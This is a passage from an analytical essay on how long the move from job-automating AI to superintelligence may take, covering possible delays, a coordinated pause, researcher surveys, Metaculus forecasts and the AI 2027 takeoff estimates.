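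A crash in AI investment seems more plausible before AI can do most jobs than after. Once AI could do the work of skilled employees for less than their wages, the chips that ran it could earn many times what they cost, so investors would need a special reason to stop investing. Competition between AI companies might push the price of AI labour down so far that customers get nearly all the benefit, or governments might forbid companies to use AI for many jobs.

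Suppose investment collapsed and training runs stopped growing. If superintelligence were 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute away and AI kept software progress at five times today's pace, reaching it would take 2.5 years instead of 1.9. The delay is small because most of the growth in effective compute would have come from software anyway. But if research depends heavily on experiments, a fixed stock of chips could hold up progress for decades, as in the earlier example where ten doublings of software efficiency took 70 years. So the effect of a crash depends mainly on how much progress AI researchers can make without more chips.

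A war over Taiwan would have a similar effect, which might last longer. Factories there make most of the world's leading AI chips, and other countries could not quickly replace that output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs those factories, announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would mean building many such plants, and countries at war might struggle to get the equipment. But existing chips outside Taiwan would keep working, and governments might, for military reasons, give AI research priority access to them.

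Export controls are less likely to delay superintelligence, because they slow only the country that can't buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, while American companies have kept expanding their computing power. Controls could delay superintelligence worldwide only if the leading country lost access to chips.

The public could also turn against data centres, which use a lot of land, power and water. In a 2025 report, the research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. But yearly investment in AI computing is many times larger, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. Local protests would probably cause a long delay only if they led to national bans in several countries. Bans on new data centres would still leave the existing ones running.

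### What would a five-year pause take?

One company can't delay superintelligence for long alone. If the leader stops, the delay lasts roughly until its nearest rival catches up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If every developer of closed models stopped while developers of open models continued at their usual pace, the delay might be only about four months. It could be longer, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models and would have to make progress without that help once they caught up.

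A five-year pause would therefore need almost every capable developer to take part, including those in China. Even a pause in nuclear weapons testing that involved only three countries lasted less than three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

The participants would also need to know that nobody was cheating. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools to verify agreements on the pace of AI, and to require companies to report how far they have automated their research. They warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because it uses its best systems internally first. They also suggest closer oversight of data centres and ways to pause particular kinds of AI research there. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that uses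 as much power as a city, but they would find it harder to tell whether its chips were serving customers or training a forbidden model.

Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough to make the transition to superintelligence last five years. In the example above, freezing training compute stretches it to only 2.5 years. Governments would also have to halve the pace of software progress. They could do this by restricting experiments, if research needs a lot of chips. But if AI researchers can make progress with few chips, as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests, a small hidden laboratory could continue the research.

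Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability would fall 243-fold in five years. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start of the pause would take about 400 at the end, and far more organisations could get that many. To stay effective, the agreement would have to lower the limit every year or also cover research into algorithms.

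Governments could try to enforce a pause by threatening rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter others from rapidly scaling up automated AI research. A credible threat might sustain a pause without much goodwill between countries, but it would also raise the risk of war. Governments could also abuse the power to pause, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, which would then continue towards superintelligence.

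Even a well-designed agreement would have to survive elections, changes of leadership and new discoveries. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each year, it would have about a 33% chance of lasting five years. With a 95% chance each year, that would rise to 77%. An agreement that strong would probably require a disaster, or a widely shared belief that one was close.

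## How long do forecasters expect the passage to take?

Many people have forecast when AI will match humans, but far fewer have forecast how long superintelligence would take after that. Central estimates of this gap range from about a year to a few decades. Some of the disagreement is only about definitions, because forecasters measure the gap between different start and end points.

### Surveys of AI researchers

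The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It measures the passage from "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher threshold than AI that can automate most jobs. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then give the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty. Machines count as vastly better if they are vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

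The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore saw a 40% chance that AI could outdo people at every task for thirty years without becoming vastly better than them. Mowshowitz calls this belief bizarre, but it seems to be common among people who publish AI research.

Those answers are hard to reconcile with the wording, though. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has recently fallen at least ninefold a year. If that continued for two years after the threshold, AI would cost less than an eightieth as much, which sounds vastly cheaper. Respondents may have overlooked the words about cost, or expected prices to stop falling. They were also more confident about technology in general, giving a median 80% chance that progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within thirty years. Perhaps they thought that huge numbers of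 AI workers could speed up technology without being much better than people.

AI Impacts ran its newest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 edition, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If rewording a question can change the date by half a century, the 60% figure can't be very firm either.

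Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. These staff know the most about how far AI already speeds up research, though they also have a financial interest in the answer.

A smaller survey may help explain why some researchers expect a delay. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives a figure of 52.4% for AGI, so at least about one researcher in six seems to expect an extra obstacle between AGI and superintelligence. Playtech also reports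 that 22.3% think AGI already exists and 5.9% think superintelligence does, so at least 16% think the passage between them has already begun.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Its question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is about the time from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Weak AGI here means a single system that passes a few set tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, which takes much less ability than doing most jobs. The superintelligent AI has to match or beat the best people at any task, including physical ones.

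A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about the time until a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

| Months from weak AGI to... | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 25% chance of less than | Median | 75% chance of less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 283 | 12 | 42 | 142 |
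| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 320 | 8 | 30 | 120 |
| Superintelligent AI | October 2025 | 332 | no figure | 33 | no figure |
| Superintelligent oracle | February 2025 | 233 | 5 | 19 | 98 |
| Superintelligent oracle | October 2025 | 240 | 5 | 22 | 159 |

In a forecasting question written by the user casens, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI was three and a half years when 283 people had answered, and under three years when 332 had. Weak AGI probably comes well before AI that can do most jobs, so the passage from job-automating AI to superintelligence would be even shorter.

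But in July 2025 these forecasters also gave a one in four chance that the delay would last more than ten years and a 12% chance that it would last more than fifty. They are volunteers with an interest in AI, and they have little to lose by being wrong, since Metaculus doesn't plan to settle the question until 2200.

### How AI 2027 arrived at about a year

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they estimated the length of the passage for that scenario. They divide the passage into three steps and guess, for each step, how long human researchers would need without AI's help or new chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

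The period being forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's whole job. Then comes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at that job. The last is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best professional in every cognitive field is twice as large as the best professional's lead over the median one.

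| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up at start and end | Median calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first step. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at five times human speed, and about two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 along the way. If it rises by the same proportion with each equal amount of progress, then

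time = years for people alone × (1 − s₁ ÷ s₂) ÷ (s₁ × ln(s₂ ÷ s₁))

where s₁ and s₂ are the speed-ups at the start and end. That gives 4 × 0.8 ÷ (5 × 1.61), or 0.4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including that chance brings the median down to about four months, in line with their published figure. The same formula reproduces the times for the other two steps.

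The three steps add up to 118 years of human research. AI gets through them in about a year only because the speed-up keeps growing. If it stayed at 5, the passage would take almost 24 years. If it stopped growing at 25, the passage would take about five years, which would still be a stall. If scarce chips limited research to about six times today's pace, as the figures for US manufacturing would imply, the passage would take about 20 years.

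The forecast therefore depends heavily on where the speed-ups come from. To get a 25-fold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company whose staff all work thirty times as fast. The staff would have only a thirtieth as many chips per hour of work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. They multiply this by 3 because there would also be thirty times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the best researcher. Then they roughly halve the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

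The evidence for these factors is thin and includes a Twitter poll, a poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another method multiplied a longer list of separate gains and gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 extend the same reasoning to researchers better than any who have ever lived.

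Assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated that the first two steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about 0.55 years and one year. Their total is more than twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's, although only three or four forecasters took part.

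### The newer model

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with a simulation, which it describes in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old method held computing power fixed, but the simulation lets it grow. It focuses on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has taken over coding, better coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, while better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more useful.

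In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only AI's research taste improves. Improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate in only 38% of the simulations. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which it now bases on how fast AI has crossed the human range at other tasks.

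With Lifland's settings, the simulation gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland's own odds are 30% and 60%. He makes the large increase in the second figure by judgement, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on how long the passage will take than on when it will begin.

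In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years for the time from automated coding to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. So he sees about a one in five chance that the passage will take a decade or more, even though he is one of the two people behind the best-known forecast that it will take one year.

Lifland also warns against calculating the gap by subtracting one median date from another. Subtracting his median date for automated coding, 2032, from his median for superintelligence, 2036, gives a gap of four years rather than two. Suppose that automating coding takes one, two or six years, with equal chances, and that the next step independently takes one, two or six years with the same chances. The median for each step is two years, but the median for both together is seven, so subtraction would suggest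 that the second step takes five. Anyone who compares separate surveys of arrival dates can make the same mistake.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model again. It now accounts for the time a company needs to train an AI before benefiting from better software, which makes very short passages less likely. The modeled passage became somewhat slower, and all three forecasters again adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the passage faster. Brendan Halstead, the third, thinks a passage of more than five years would be quite unlikely if the model included AI's help with hardware. But he also gives a 25% chance that unknown delays make even the part from automated coding to AI at the level of top experts last at least six months.

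These forecasts all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, but Kokotajlo wants it to develop more slowly. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, describe his group's Plan A, a proposal to replace the race between AI developers with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. Although he forecasts a short passage, it could therefore be long if governments do what he recommends.

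Davidson's 2023 simulation produced a similar estimate. In it, AI went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, becoming able to automate most jobs along the way. Davidson expected superhuman AI within another year.

### Scott Alexander's estimates

Alexander's median is four years from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that beats the top geniuses in 90% of fields, which is about twice Lifland's. Alexander also starts from a later milestone, since AI could automate coding well before it could do most office work. But his end point is easier to reach in one way, because in *My AI Opinions* he counts separate systems, such as one AI that is smarter than Einstein at physics and another that is better than Mozart at music.

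He argues that the gap could be short because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. His reasons for a longer gap include chip shortages and a lack of training data above the human level. He also expects AI's abilities to be very uneven. An AI might beat experts because it is far better than humans at part of a task, while making idiotic mistakes in the rest, and it would have to fix all those mistakes to reach genius level.

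Alexander's median estimate of ten years until a century of technological progress happens in a single year has a different basis. He points out that new technology usually depends on many people using and tinkering with the previous generation. If each generation took more than a year to spread, no intelligence could produce a century's worth of technology in a year. He doubts that this limit is absolute, because technology already advances many orders of magnitude faster than it did in ancient times.

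He keeps all of this separate from the time employers would need to adopt AI, which depends more on regulation, training and company habits. In his most likely scenario, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031 and has taken over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, around the time that century-a-year superintelligence arrives. Both changes take six to eight years, but for different reasons. If a government made it harder to replace workers, AI would take over jobs more slowly, but this might have little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

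### Who expects a slower passage?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued in March 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy rather than from automating research. They believe people overrate how much research contributes to economic growth compared with investment and other improvements. They also point out that AI research needs chips for experiments, and that a researcher's job takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, so AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too.

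Erdil and Barnett think AI could make the economy grow explosively, and they went on to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. But they expect the growth to come from AI workers in every industry, whose output pays for more chips, factories and robots. They don't expect AI research to suddenly race ahead of everything else. If they are right, software progress would speed up only a little in the first years after AI could do most jobs. If progress continued at recent rates, effective compute would take about five years to grow by 6 orders of magnitude.

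AI companies have automated much of their own coding before most other industries have automated anything comparable, which suggests that AI research could be automated sooner than most other work. But software development is also one of the largest kinds of office work, so broad automation would look roughly like this at the start too.

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway AI progress. In a 2014 essay, he argued that the difficulty of designing a smarter mind probably grows faster than the designer's intelligence. In that case, *r* is below 1 and progress fades even without a spike in difficulty.

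Naam also observed that a company like Intel, with thousands of engineers and powerful computers, is already a kind of superhuman intelligence that uses its chips to design better ones, yet it has never taken off. This is good evidence about clever organisations, but a company whose engineers were AIs running on chips could double their number whenever the chips doubled in power, which Intel couldn't do. If *r* for chip technology is about 5, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, such a company's progress would accelerate, at least until factories and experiments held it back.

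### How good is the track record?

AI researchers have tended to underestimate recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's forecasts of how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. In May, before the survey closed, METR estimated this length at three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already within the range that the median expert predicted for December. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 17 years closer between 2022 and 2024.

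*AI 2027* overestimated progress, but its error was smaller. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the passage also ran at 75% of the forecast speed, it would take 16 months instead of a year. But people still did most of the research during this period, so the record can't show whether AI will eventually make research hundreds of times faster. The researchers who underestimated progress could still be right that a long gap follows human-level AI.

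Readers can also misread expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of its panel would choose each one as the best match. On average, they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. A note to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that it first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected. The two measures differ because an expert could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect about a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario.

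The forecasts of one to four years are also less independent than they look. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he defends its forecast of about a year by arguing that many small gains in research speed would compound even with a fixed stock of chips. In *My AI Opinions*, he says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on when AI milestones will arrive. Davidson argues that better researchers could make up for scarce chips, citing what appears to be the same survey of eight people that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. An error in these shared sources could make several of these forecasts too short.

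### Which premises do they dispute?

Kokotajlo and Lifland hardly need Mowshowitz's first premise, that most jobs include AI research, because they measure the passage from the point when AI automates the coding in that research. They accept that research would then go much faster, but Lifland still gives a one in five chance that the passage takes a decade or more. In the model's slow cases, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's research taste improves, and progress has to wait for more chips. Lifland's estimate doesn't depend on a spike in difficulty, so to that extent he disagrees with the fourth premise, that only a spike could cause a long stall.

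Naam rejects the fourth premise more firmly, because he thinks steadily rising difficulty is enough to make it false. Erdil and Barnett accept the second premise, about money and cheap labour, but dispute the third, because they doubt that cheap research labour would speed up AI research much without many more chips. Alexander leaves the third premise open because he doesn't know what happens when a company has far more AI talent than computing power.

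Some researchers told Cybernews that superintelligence needs a breakthrough and AGI doesn't. They come closest to denying the fifth premise, that a spike at that point is improbable, but they would still have to explain why millions of AI researchers couldn't find the breakthrough quickly. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave probabilities without reasons, so we can't tell which premise they doubt.
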